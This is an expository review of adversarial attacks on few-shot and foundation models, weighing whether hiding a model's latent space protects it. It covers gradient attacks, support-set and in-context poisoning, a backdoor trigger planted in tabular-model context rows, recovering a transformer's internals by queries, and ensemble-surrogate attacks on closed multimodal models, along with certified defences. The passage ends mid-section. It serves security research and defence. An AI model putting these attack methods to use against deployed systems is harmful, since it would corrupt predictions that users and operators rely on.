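# Adversarial analysis of black-box foundation models with inaccessible latent spaces

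## Few-shot models, latent spaces and levels of access

Adversarial analysis is the search for ways to make a machine-learning model fail, either through inputs that the model handles incorrectly or through changes to its training examples that corrupt what it learns. Attackers and auditors use largely the same methods for opposite purposes. Both now spend much of their effort on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to theirs over the internet but keep the internals private. Customers can send inputs and receive answers, but they cannot see the model's latent space, the space of internal vectors in which it encodes inputs. They also cannot compute gradients through the model, which would show how the result changes when a number in the input or inside the model changes slightly.

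Many security studies of smaller models assume that the attacker has access to the model's internals. In *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering*, Tan, Chong and colleagues (2020) gave their attacker the model's weights, its architecture and the labelled examples it was learning from. This is a sensible worst case for testing a defence, but people who rent a closed model have far less access, and how much the difference matters is disputed. Understanding the dispute requires knowing how a few-shot model classifies, where an attack uses the latent space, and what outsiders can see.

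### How a prototype classifier works

A few-shot model learns a new task from a handful of labelled examples. Those examples are its support set, and the inputs it must then classify are its query set. (A "query" on its own means something else in this field: one request to a model and the answer it returns.)

One of the simplest designs comes from Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. Its main part is an encoder, also called a feature extractor or backbone, which is a neural network f that turns an input x into a latent vector f(x). In their test on small photographs, the encoder took in a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, about 21,000 numbers, and put out a vector of 1,600. The classifier then averages the latent vectors of each class's n support examples. The average is the class's prototype:

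cₖ = [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)] / n

A new input goes to the class with the nearest prototype. To get probabilities as well, the model compares the distances d:

p(class k) = exp(−d(f(x), cₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(f(x), cⱼ))

Snell and colleagues found that squared Euclidean distance worked best for the distance d. They trained the encoder on many small practice tasks. For each task, they drew a few classes at random, split their examples into a support set and a query set, and adjusted the weights to raise the probability of the right class. The trained encoder could handle classes that were not in its training data. Given five new classes, the model classified 49% of new images correctly with one labelled photograph of each class and 68% with five, where guessing would give 20%.

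Suppose the latent space has only two dimensions and each class has two support examples. Class A's vectors are (1, 1) and (3, 3), so its prototype is (2, 2). Class B's are (6, 1) and (8, 3), so its prototype is (7, 2). A new input is mapped to (4, 2). Its squared distance is 4 to A's prototype and 9 to B's, so the model assigns it to A with a probability of 99.3%.

Moving a single support vector of class A from (1, 1) to (−2, 1) shifts the prototype of A to (0.5, 2). The new input has not changed, but its squared distance to A is now 12.25, compared with 9 to B, so the model assigns it to B with a probability of 96%.

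| | Prototype of A | Prototype of B | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, 2) | (7, 2) | 4 | 9 | A |
| After moving one support vector | (0.5, 2) | (7, 2) | 12.25 | 9 | B |

This is easy because the support set is small. With two examples per class, shifting one vector by 3 moves the average by 1.5. With ten, the same shift would move the average by 0.3, and the input at (4, 2) would stay in class A.

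### Evasion and poisoning

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes evasion, in which the attacker changes an input to a trained model, from poisoning, in which the attacker changes what the model learns from. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present.

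Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, restated evasion and poisoning for few-shot models, where evasion is an attack on the query set and poisoning is an attack on the support set. The worked example above was poisoning. Evasion would leave the prototypes unchanged and push the new input from (4, 2) past the midpoint at 4.5, say to (4.6, 2), where B is nearer. That move is much shorter, but it causes only one wrong answer, while the moved support vector distorts every later prediction that depends on A's prototype.

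Few-shot learning also allows poisoning after deployment. NIST places poisoning in the training stage, but a few-shot model continues to take in labelled examples once deployed, so an attacker can poison it without access to the original training run.

The example simplified both cases by moving vectors directly. This is a latent-space perturbation, and it requires access to the model's internals. An attacker who can only submit images has to make an input-space perturbation, a change to the pixels, and rely on the encoder to turn it into the desired move. Most small changes to an image hardly shift the latent vector in any useful direction, so the attacker has to find one that does.

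### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this problem as a constrained maximisation. Let L be the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the true label y a low probability, and let δ be the change to the input:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Under this constraint, no pixel may change by more than ε. Tan and colleagues, for instance, set ε at 12 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, so a pixel at 100 had to stay between 88 and 112.

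In a poisoning attack, the attacker applies the change δ to the support images instead and computes the loss on their own query set, which Oldewage and colleagues call the seed query set. The attacker hopes that an attack tuned on this set will also spoil predictions on unseen inputs.

The standard method for this problem is projected gradient descent. The attacker performs gradient ascent on the loss, which is equivalent to gradient descent on its negative.

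1. Start from the original image plus random noise within the bound ε.
2. Run the model forward: encode the images, form the prototypes, measure the distances, compute the loss.
3. Run it backward to find, for every pixel, whether raising its brightness would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Pull any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the edge of it. This is the projection.
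6. Repeat from the second step until the loss stops rising, then perhaps start again from other noise.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))]

The third step is where the latent space comes in. By the chain rule, the gradient at the pixels is a product of two things:

∇ₓL = Jᵀ · ∇ᵥL

Here v is the latent vector f(x), and ∇ᵥL is the direction in latent space that raises the loss fastest. J is the encoder's Jacobian, the table of how much each coordinate of v changes with each pixel. In the worked example, ∇ᵥL for the new input at (4, 2) is about (0.067, 0), which points straight at class B. For either of class A's support vectors, it is about (−0.013, 0), which points away from the new input. The example moved (1, 1) in this direction. Both gradients are tiny because the model is initially very confident, but their size does not matter because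 the method keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel.

An outsider lacks J, which depends on the encoder's weights and differs from image to image. Without J, knowing that a vector should move left is not enough to work out which pixels to brighten. An outsider to a closed model usually lacks v and the prototypes too. A poisoning attack requires still more of the model's internals. Oldewage and colleagues had to backpropagate through the whole adaptation step, in which the support set determines the classifier. In a prototype model, that step is just the averaging, which contributes the factor 1/n.

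Mądry and colleagues tested projected gradient descent with full access to the model, running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places but reached nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. They could not rule out rare, isolated inputs that do more damage, and the experiment covered only small image classifiers of 2017, for handwritten digits and tiny photographs. Still, it made projected gradient descent the usual benchmark, and running that attack requires access to the weights.

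### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by what a person can do with a system:

- Black-box access: the person designs inputs, sends them, and studies the outputs.
- Grey-box access: the person also sees some of the internals, such as the activations of certain neurons or the vectors into which the model first converts its input.
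- White-box access: the person has the weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further.
- De facto white-box access: the person can run any computation on the model, gradients included, but cannot copy the weights.
- Outside-the-box access: the person gets information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

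The last of these is separate from the others, since an auditor could read every document about a model and still have no gradients, or the reverse. There is a separate dispute about what each level lets an auditor find. For projected gradient descent, the distinction is clear because white-box and de facto white-box access supply J, and black-box access does not.

NIST defines levels of access by what an attacker knows rather than what the attacker is permitted to do. Its white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data. Casper and colleagues would class some of that knowledge as outside-the-box access. The two schemes are harder to reconcile on scores. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities, whose logarithms are called log-probabilities. Casper and colleagues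 treat such probabilities as internals, so a tester who sees them has grey-box access. NIST counts attacks that use logits or confidence scores as black-box and calls them score-based. It calls attacks that use only the final label decision-based.

Two experiments may both be called "black-box" even if one tester could see a fine-grained score and the other only a yes or no. The tester with the score can measure whether a small change helped, while the other learns nothing until the answer flips.

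### What a commercial interface returns

In practice, closed models sit near the bottom of this scale, and the leading companies have been restricting access further. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main programming interface, a response contains text or a refusal. Developers can also request extras, including log-probabilities and the model's reasoning in encrypted form, which they can send back with the next request but cannot read. The extras do not include activations, latent vectors or gradients.

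Even log-probabilities are becoming less available. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only with the model's reasoning switched off, which GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025 and wrote that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". A developer, J_Kvt, later found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash did not return them, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt was told that the 3.X models no longer provide log-probabilities and that this is intended. Anthropic's interface for running software written for OpenAI's models on Claude has a log-probabilities field, but it is always empty.

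An outsider may be testing a model together with its safety filters. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs separate classifiers that check the output for cyber and biological misuse as the model generates it, and these can pause or block an answer. A tester whose request is blocked therefore cannot tell whether the model itself would have complied. According to Casper and colleagues, one limit of black-box testing is that the tester cannot study a filter and the model behind it separately.

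### Examples in a prompt as a support set

Language models also do few-shot learning. A user can paste four customer complaints into a prompt, label each one "billing" or "delivery", and add a fifth without a label. A capable model will usually continue with a fitting label. The four labelled complaints serve as the support set and the fifth as the query set. The model's weights don't change; it adapts to the task while reading the prompt, much as a prototype classifier adapts by averaging.

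Both kinds of attack also apply to few-shot models. Rewording the fifth complaint so that the model mislabels it is evasion. Tampering with one of the four examples is poisoning, which is a realistic concern when software fills the prompt with examples from a database that other people can write to.

The parallel has limits. A language model does not compute an explicit average of its examples, so there is no prototype whose movement could be calculated by hand, and the order of the examples can matter. Text also comes in whole tokens. As NIST points out, an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel, and the altered text must keep its meaning. Gradients can suggest which token to swap, but the attacker must then try actual replacements. Images remove some of this difficulty. GPT-6 Astra accepts them alongside text, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so an outsider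 can submit an image with any pixel changes but cannot compute which changes would work.

### Protection or concealment

People disagree about whether withholding the latent space protects a model or only hides its faults. The argument for protection follows from the chain rule above. An attacker without J has to guess, estimate the gradient from the model's outputs, or build the attack on a surrogate model (an accessible stand-in) and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model. Oldewage and colleagues expected their poisoned support sets to transfer well, but found that a modest change of encoder weakened them.

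Casper and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same obstacle. They argue that black-box methods are unreliable for finding precisely the failures that ordinary test sets miss, including backdoors. A model may therefore still contain a backdoor even if an audit finds none.

Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of small photographs to resist attack. It kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks with full access to the network, and more than 64% against attacks without that access. A defender can read the 18-point gap as the protection that secrecy provided, while an auditor can read it as the amount by which an outside test would have overrated the network's robustness. Both readings seem right. The defender and the auditor disagree about whether attackers will continue to lack both access and a good substitute for the gradient, and whether a fault that outsiders cannot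 find today does any harm in the meantime.

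## The view that a hidden latent space protects a model

The most damaging attacks on few-shot models are also the most specific to one encoder. An attacker with gradients can tailor every change to that encoder, but the same changes may have little effect on a model with a different one. Keeping the encoder private would therefore leave attackers with weaker, general-purpose methods. This is the best technical argument for secrecy, and developers combine it with safety arguments.

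### Developers' reasons for secrecy

Companies withhold model details partly to stay ahead of competitors, but they also cite safety. OpenAI gave both reasons for leaving GPT-4's size, architecture and training method out of its March 2023 technical report. Anthropic tightened the security around its model weights when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would give real help to people trying to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

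Anyone with a model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests, and can run it without the provider's filters or monitoring. The provider cannot recall the weights once other people have copies. Gradient access is a separate danger because attackers could use it to develop inputs that also work on the version the provider sells.

These arguments support different amounts of secrecy. The danger of retraining is a reason to guard the weights, but not to hide the latent vector of a customer's own input. To justify hiding the vector too, a provider has to show that knowing the encoder would help attackers. The clearest evidence comes from small image classifiers.

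### Adversarial support poisoning

Oldewage and colleagues published their poisoning attack in 2022 and called it adversarial support poisoning. Their main test model was Simple CNAPS, a few-shot image classifier that extends the prototype design. Before it forms prototypes, a second network processes the whole support set and adjusts the encoder to suit the task. It does this through FiLM layers (short for feature-wise linear modulation), which rescale and shift the encoder's internal features:

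adjusted feature = ζ · feature + β

A support image therefore affects predictions both by moving the prototype of its class and by changing ζ and β, which alter how the encoder processes every image.

Let g stand for this whole adaptation step, which turns the support images x and their labels y into classifier settings ψ = g(x, y). Let F be the adapted classifier, and let x* be the attacker's own query images, with true labels y*. The attack is the usual constrained maximisation, with the change δ now inside g:

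maximise L(F(x*, g(x + δ, y)), y*) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker solves this with projected gradient descent, but the gradient now has to pass through g:

∇ₓL = (∂ψ/∂x)ᵀ · ∇_ψL

Here ∇_ψL is the change to the classifier's settings ψ that would raise the loss fastest, and ∂ψ/∂x describes how each pixel of each support image affects those settings. Since ψ depends on all the support images at once, the best change to one image depends on the changes to the others. Oldewage and colleagues call a set of images changed together in this way a colluding set.

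The paper compares this with a swap attack, which takes less compute and does not use g. The attacker runs an ordinary evasion attack on some images, then puts them into the support set with their true labels. If the encoder maps an altered picture of a plane close to the birds, that picture will move the plane prototype towards the birds.

In the first test, which was white-box, the attacker altered 20% of the support images, spread over all classes, and could change each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range. The images came from META-DATASET, a collection of image-classification benchmarks, and from a few added datasets. Across the ten datasets reported, Simple CNAPS correctly classified an average of 65% of new images with clean support sets, 51% after the swap attack and 21% after the tailored attack. The tailored attack cut accuracy from 79% to 7% on pictures of aircraft. Accuracy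 fell least on handwritten digits, from 90% to 69%. All figures are for query images that the attacker had not used to build the attack.

### The same attack on a second encoder

Oldewage and colleagues then built the attack on one version of Simple CNAPS and tried it on two others. The surrogate model used an encoder called ResNet18 A (a small, standard image network) with its FiLM layers switched on. One target model was the same network with FiLM switched off. The other used ResNet18 B, which the researchers had trained on the same data under similar conditions, but without FiLM. The surrogate was about as close to the targets as an attacker could hope to get without having the target model itself.

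The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, when the attacker altered half of the support images.

| Model | No attack | Tailored attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 A with FiLM (surrogate) | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| ResNet18 A without FiLM | 50.5% | 32.7% | 28.2% |
| ResNet18 B without FiLM | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |

The tailored attack eliminated nearly all of the surrogate's accuracy but lowered ResNet18 B's by only 11 points, about as much as the swap attack did. Switching off FiLM preserved most of A's accuracy, although the rest of the network was the same.

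This test favored the attacker by letting each pixel change by up to 30% of the brightness range, about six times the limit that Tan and colleagues set. Many people would notice such changes, though Oldewage and colleagues called them mostly imperceptible. The attack did transfer well when the attacker altered every support image, cutting ResNet18 B's accuracy from 39% to 10%. But an attacker who controls every support image hardly needs subtle perturbations, because they could simply mislabel the images.

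In a further test on ImageNet photographs, with changes limited to 10% of the brightness range, the tailored attack did worse than the swap attack. It lowered ResNet18 B's accuracy from 46% to 42%, while the swap attack lowered it to 36%. Strangely, the swap attack did less damage to its own surrogate, where accuracy fell from 54% to 51%, and it is hard to say why.

### Four attempts to rescue the attack

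Oldewage and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor transfer. The surrogate and target models might draw the boundaries between classes in different places, or the attack might have overfitted, meaning that it exploited quirks of one encoder and one support set. They tried four remedies:

- **Relabelling.** The attacker collects the target model's predictions for the support images and gives the surrogate those labels instead of the true ones. This brings the surrogate's class boundaries closer to the target's.
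- **Hot start.** The attacker spends half of the rounds on an ordinary evasion attack and the other half on the tailored one, hoping to begin near a solution that transfers.
- **Shuffling.** The attacker keeps replacing the clean images in the support set while building the attack, so that the poisoned images do not depend on particular neighbours.
- **Dropout.** The attacker randomly disables or blurs some FiLM adjustments in the surrogate, so that the attack cannot rely on any one of them.

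The next table shows what three of these did to ResNet18 B on CIFAR-100, again with half of the support images altered.

| Remedy | No attack | Tailored attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| Relabelling | 43.9% | 19.2% | 21.4% |
| Shuffling | 41.3% | 30.0% | 31.0% |
| Dropout, layer by layer | 38.3% | 26.5% | 30.5% |

Oldewage and colleagues tested hot start on ImageNet photographs, where it was no better than the plain tailored attack and sometimes worse. Shuffling didn't help the attack either. When the attacker poisoned only 20% of the support set and shuffled the rest, ResNet18 B's accuracy fell only from 55% to 52%.

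The effect of dropout is less clear than the researchers suggest. They describe the difference between the tailored and swap attacks as statistically insignificant, but the two attacks' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap when layer-by-layer dropout is used. Still, the tailored attack with this dropout left ResNet18 B only about two points less accurate than the one without it.

Relabelling was the only remedy that made a large difference, and it helped the swap attack almost as much as the tailored attack, which never regained the large lead it had on its own encoder. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a geometric explanation for such failures, based on how different models arrange their latent spaces.

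For a provider, it is encouraging that such a small difference was enough. ResNet18 B was an ordinary, unhardened encoder that the attacker did not have.

### What else a closed model conceals

In these experiments the attacker knew almost everything except the target's encoder. Someone attacking a commercial foundation model faces more unknowns:

- **Preprocessing.** The provider may resize or compress an image, or rewrite a text, before it reaches the model. Finely tuned changes may not survive this.
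- **The adaptation rule.** The attacker may not know whether the system averages the examples, trains on them or pastes them into a prompt, or which hidden instructions surround them.
- **Filters.** A separate classifier may block the input or the answer.
- **Version changes.** The provider can replace the model, and an attack built for the old one may stop working.

The FiLM test suggests that the adaptation rule matters a good deal, since changing it protected a model even though the attacker had its encoder weights. ResNet18 B gives some idea of what a version change might do, because it is roughly the result of retraining on similar data. But providers often keep old versions running for months so that their customers' software doesn't break, which also gives attackers time.

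Preprocessing and filters can also be useful when everyone knows about them. A filter that catches most poisoned examples will still catch many after its design leaks, although attackers will then start working around it. A version change protects a model only while the attacker lacks the new version.

### When the support set is a prompt

A language model has no separate step g, because it adapts to the examples in its prompt as part of its ordinary computation. Anyone with the weights can take gradients through that computation, so the white-box analysis still applies in principle.

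For a very simple transformer (the network design behind language models), the attack has an exact solution. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied models that learn linear relations from a prompt. Each example pairs a list of numbers xᵢ with a value yᵢ, and the model has to predict the value for a new input x*. After training, a transformer with one simplified layer makes a prediction of this form:

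ŷ = (1/M) · Σᵢ yᵢ · (xᵢᵀ Γ x*)

M is the number of examples and Γ is a matrix that training has fixed. Every example adds its own term to the sum. An attacker can therefore replace a single example and solve for the value that makes the prediction equal any target t:

y_adv = (M · t − R) / (x_advᵀ Γ x*)

Here x_adv and y_adv make up the replacement example, and R is the sum of the other examples' terms. The model has no way to discard an outlier, so one bad example out of forty gives the attacker complete control. But to do the calculation, the attacker needs to know Γ, the other examples, and the input the model will be asked about.

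Anwar and colleagues also ran gradient-based attacks on larger transformers with the GPT-2 architecture. The attacks transferred readily between small models of this type but poorly between larger ones, even when the larger models differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. If this holds more widely, a provider gets some protection from training its own model. However, the evidence comes from artificial problems with 20 numbers per input, and language models learn from far more varied material.

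A test on real language models came from He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*. They used Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the surrogate, and looked for small edits to the examples that would shift its internal vectors as far as possible. For an example with vectors hₗ before the edit and h′ₗ after it, where l is the layer, they solved

maximise minₗ ‖ hₗ/‖hₗ‖ − h′ₗ/‖h′ₗ‖ ‖

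The researchers tried to make the smallest shift in any layer as large as possible, because adding noise to all layers had hurt the model more than adding it to one. They allowed at most five edits per example and kept its label the same. Since text comes in whole tokens, they tried candidate edits one at a time and kept whichever raised the score most.

They then put the edited examples into prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table averages the accuracy they reported on five classification tasks, such as judging film reviews and sorting news stories.

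| Examples in the prompt | Llama 2 7B (surrogate) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72% | 76% | 86% |
| Random labels | 58% | 74% | 81% |
| Five words replaced | 15% | 63% | 75% |
| Five characters replaced | 22% | 65% | 77% |
| Five tokens added | 15% | 62% | 74% |

The pattern resembles the one for image classifiers. Replacing words lowered the surrogate's score by 57 points and GPT-4's by about 11, so the attack lost most, but not all, of its effect on the closed model.

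It is unclear how much of the remaining damage came from the search in latent space. He and colleagues did not compare their edits with five random ones, which might also have lowered GPT-4's accuracy. They chose replacement words whose vectors were similar to those of the original words, but opposites such as "good" and "bad" often have similar vectors too, so some of the supposed synonyms may have made the labels wrong. They also edited every example available for the prompt. When they edited only a tenth, Llama 2's accuracy on film reviews fell by about 7 points instead of 70.

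Two of their other tests, both on Llama 2, are relevant to what providers conceal. When GPT-4 paraphrased the poisoned examples first, average accuracy recovered from 15% to 65% for the added tokens, but only to 40% for the replaced words. A hidden rewriting step would therefore weaken some of these attacks, but a hidden prompt template would not. On film reviews, the word-replacement attack left accuracy at about 18% with each of three templates, including two the researchers had not used to build it.

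The newest study of manipulated examples is less comforting for providers, because its strongest attack does not use the latent space. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL in November 2026. These foundation models for tables take labelled rows as context (the support set) and classify new rows without further training. The models received 2,000 labelled rows describing network traffic and had to tell malicious traffic from harmless traffic.

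The researchers set a few columns in some of those rows to ten standard deviations above the average and labelled the rows harmless. This planted a backdoor triggered by the extreme values. With only ten poisoned rows, 96% of the malicious rows that carried the trigger got past TabPFN-2.5, and 99.7% got past TabICL. Accuracy on ordinary rows hardly changed. *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in language models, where a few poisoned examples in the prompt can plant a backdoor.

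This trigger was crude, and a simple outlier check would probably catch it. Subtler manipulation had less effect. With a fifth of the context made up of malicious rows labelled as harmless, TabPFN-2.5 had 99% accuracy and TabICL had 88%. Filling a fifth of the context with genuine, correctly labelled rows close to the other class had no clear effect on either model.

Language models may be more sensitive to correct examples. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports a test with 32 labelled film reviews in the prompt. The researchers altered some of the reviews and updated the labels to match. Accuracy generally fell as the share of altered reviews rose, though how far it fell depended heavily on the model's size and generation.

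A few examples in a prompt can still have a large effect on the predictions, as they can with image classifiers. But an outsider can no longer calculate the most harmful change that nobody would notice, which matters a lot only if someone is inspecting the examples.

### Objections

The relabelling result counts against the view that hiding the latent space protects a model. Relabelling increased the relative accuracy loss that the tailored attack caused in ResNet18 B from 28% to 56%. It required only the target's predictions for the support images, and META-DATASET's support sets contain at most 500 images. A few hundred queries were therefore enough to recover much of the attack strength lost when the encoder was hidden.

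An outsider can recover the matrix Γ in Anwar and colleagues' simplified transformer from the model's answers. Suppose a prompt contains one example, whose value is 1 and whose numbers are all 0 except for a 1 in position i, and a new input that is all 0 except for a 1 in position j. By the formula above, the answer is exactly the entry of Γ in row i and column j. With 20 numbers per input, 400 such queries reveal the whole matrix. Real foundation models are far more complex, but the example shows that secrecy about a model's internals depends on what its answers reveal.

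Nassiri and colleagues tested a more realistic case. They trained a small neural network to copy the probabilities that each tabular model gave for clean rows, and it agreed with the original on 98–99% of predictions. They then ran projected gradient descent on the copy to alter test rows. The altered rows changed TabPFN-2.5's prediction more often than random noise of the same size did, by up to 38 percentage points on one dataset and up to 54 on the other. The attack could change every column freely, so some of the altered rows may not correspond to any real network traffic. It also needed the model's probabilities, which the makers of closed language models have been withdrawing. A defender can fairly argue from this that models should return less information.

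A second objection is that hiding the encoder removed the better method's advantage, but simple attacks still partly worked. The swap attack needs no gradients through the adaptation step and no knowledge of the target, yet it cut ResNet18 B's accuracy by a quarter, and by half with relabelling.

The evidence is also narrow. Oldewage and colleagues worked with a small image network in 2022 and built each attack on a single surrogate. Their results do not rule out that an attack built on several encoders at once would transfer better. The four remedies they tried failed, but another might work. They concluded that poor transfer keeps adversarial support poisoning from being used in real life, since attackers will rarely have access to a target's internals. That seems right for the attack they tested, but too strong as a prediction about later ones.

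Finally, secrecy can end suddenly. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. A provider that relies only on hiding its encoder would have no protection once the encoder leaked.

### What a defender with inside access can prove

The provider can see the latent space even if nobody else can, and this allows defences that do not depend on secrecy. Some only detect attacks, such as the method in *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2021). It holds back one support image, classifies it using the others, then filters the others and classifies it again. A large change in the scores suggests poisoning. In an earlier version of this detector by the same team, an ordinary image-reconstruction filter worked poorly until it was also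 trained to preserve the classifier's own latent vectors, which requires inside access. A simple filter that smooths the pixels worked reasonably well without that access.

Other defences make the model harder to fool. Anwar and colleagues trained transformers on prompts with a few corrupted examples, and the models also withstood attacks with more corrupted examples than the training prompts had. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani (2025) made tabular models more robust to altered test inputs by gradually replacing rows of the context with adversarially altered ones, without changing the weights.

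The strongest defences come with a proof. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents LeFCert, a few-shot classifier built on CLIP, an openly available model that maps images and text into the same latent space. The proof assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model and the data and can change up to T support examples arbitrarily.

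The main idea is to stop extreme examples from counting. For each class, LeFCert measures the distance from the new input to every support example in latent space, discards the M largest and M smallest distances, and adds up the rest. Suppose that each class has five examples and M is 2, so that only the middle distance counts:

- Class A's distances are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so its score is 0.4.
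- Class B's distances are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so its score is 0.9.

The lower score wins, so the answer is A. An attacker who changes one of A's examples can raise A's score no higher than 0.5, however extreme the change, because the middle value can move by only one place. Changing two of A's examples can raise its score no higher than 0.6, and changing two of B's can lower B's score no lower than 0.7. Changing one example in each class leaves A at 0.5 and B at 0.8 at worst. A therefore still wins after any attack on two examples. With three changes to class A, the attacker controls the middle value and the guarantee fails.

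In general, the prediction is safe if, for every way of splitting the T changes between the winning class and a rival, the winner's worst score is lower than the rival's best. LeFCert adds a second term to the score, based on the name of each class. CLIP can encode the name as well, which provides a reference point that an attacker cannot move by tampering with the support examples.

Lai and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof also holds. They compared LeFCert with an earlier method that uses trimmed distances without class names, and a voting method that splits the support set into separate groups, trains a classifier on each and takes the majority answer. The table gives the results on Tiered-ImageNet, a photograph dataset, using five classes with ten examples each.

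| Method | No poisoning | 1 example poisoned | 3 poisoned | 5 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 88% | 82% | 66% | 0% |
| Trimmed distances | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| Trimmed distances and class names (LeFCert) | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% |

The drop to zero comes at five poisoned examples because LeFCert, given ten examples per class, can discard at most four from each end, so a fifth poisoned example in the same class can get into the sum. If the attacker can make only tiny changes to each image, a slower variant can still certify 48% of inputs with seven poisoned examples, but it took about an hour on a test that LeFCert finished in five seconds.

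The table uses only 50 test images per dataset, so each image is worth two percentage points. In a larger test with 500 images, LeFCert certified 85% with three poisoned examples and 71% with four. The guarantee covers only changes to the support set, not an attacker who alters the new input or a backdoor already in the encoder.

LeFCert needs latent vectors, so a customer who receives only text from a closed model cannot use it. The voting method does not need them, because its guarantee depends on each poisoned example affecting only one group and therefore only one vote. In principle, a customer could spread the examples over several prompts and take the majority answer, as long as the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. In Lai and colleagues' tests with three poisoned examples, trimmed distances alone beat voting by 4 points on Tiered-ImageNet and by 12 on a set of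 tiny photographs, but did not beat it on pictures of birds. Most of LeFCert's lead came from the class names.

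## The view that a substitute model is enough for an attacker

An attacker who cannot see a closed model's encoder can download other encoders and build the attack on those. Oldewage and colleagues had little success when they used a single surrogate model to poison support sets. In 2026, researchers attacking commercial models used several surrogates and altered the input image instead of the labelled examples, and their attacks often worked. The 2026 results are the best evidence for the view that hiding a latent space protects little.

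### Why closed encoders may resemble open ones

A commercial model that accepts images usually has a vision encoder. The encoder turns the picture into latent vectors, a small network converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. The language model never receives the pixels, so if the vectors for a picture of a butterfly resemble those for a cat, it will describe a cat. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) states that many of these commercial models use a ready-made encoder such as CLIP.

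OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the encoders in their current models. On this view, the secrecy matters less than it seems, because the companies presumably train on much the same kind of pictures and captions as everyone else. Two encoders trained separately on such material will probably both place dogs near wolves and far from lorries, even if their coordinates are unrelated. An attacker who alters a picture so that several open encoders place it among pictures of a different subject may therefore get the same result from a closed one.

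That last step could fail. Two encoders can arrange ordinary photographs in the same way and still respond differently to slight pixel changes, because the response depends on the Jacobian J. Only experiments can show how often the attack transfers.

### The surrogate objective

The attacker picks a target image, say a man asleep among cats, and alters a source image, say a butterfly, until the surrogate encoders give both pictures nearly the same latent vector. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, write the problem for M surrogate encoders f₁ to f_M in this form:

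maximise (1/M) · Σₘ sim(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_target)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker can again use projected gradient descent, but the gradient is now an average over the surrogates:

∇_δ = (1/M) · Σₘ Jₘᵀ · ∇ᵥ simₘ

Every Jacobian in this sum belongs to a model that the attacker has downloaded, so the attacker does not need to query the target before the final attempt. Researchers used this approach against Google's Bard chatbot in 2023. Most later methods are meant to stop the attack from overfitting to its surrogates.

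### Ensembles, crops and patches

Overfitting is easiest to understand by splitting each surrogate's gradient into a part s that other encoders share and a private part rₘ. The average over the surrogates is then

s + (1/M) · Σₘ rₘ

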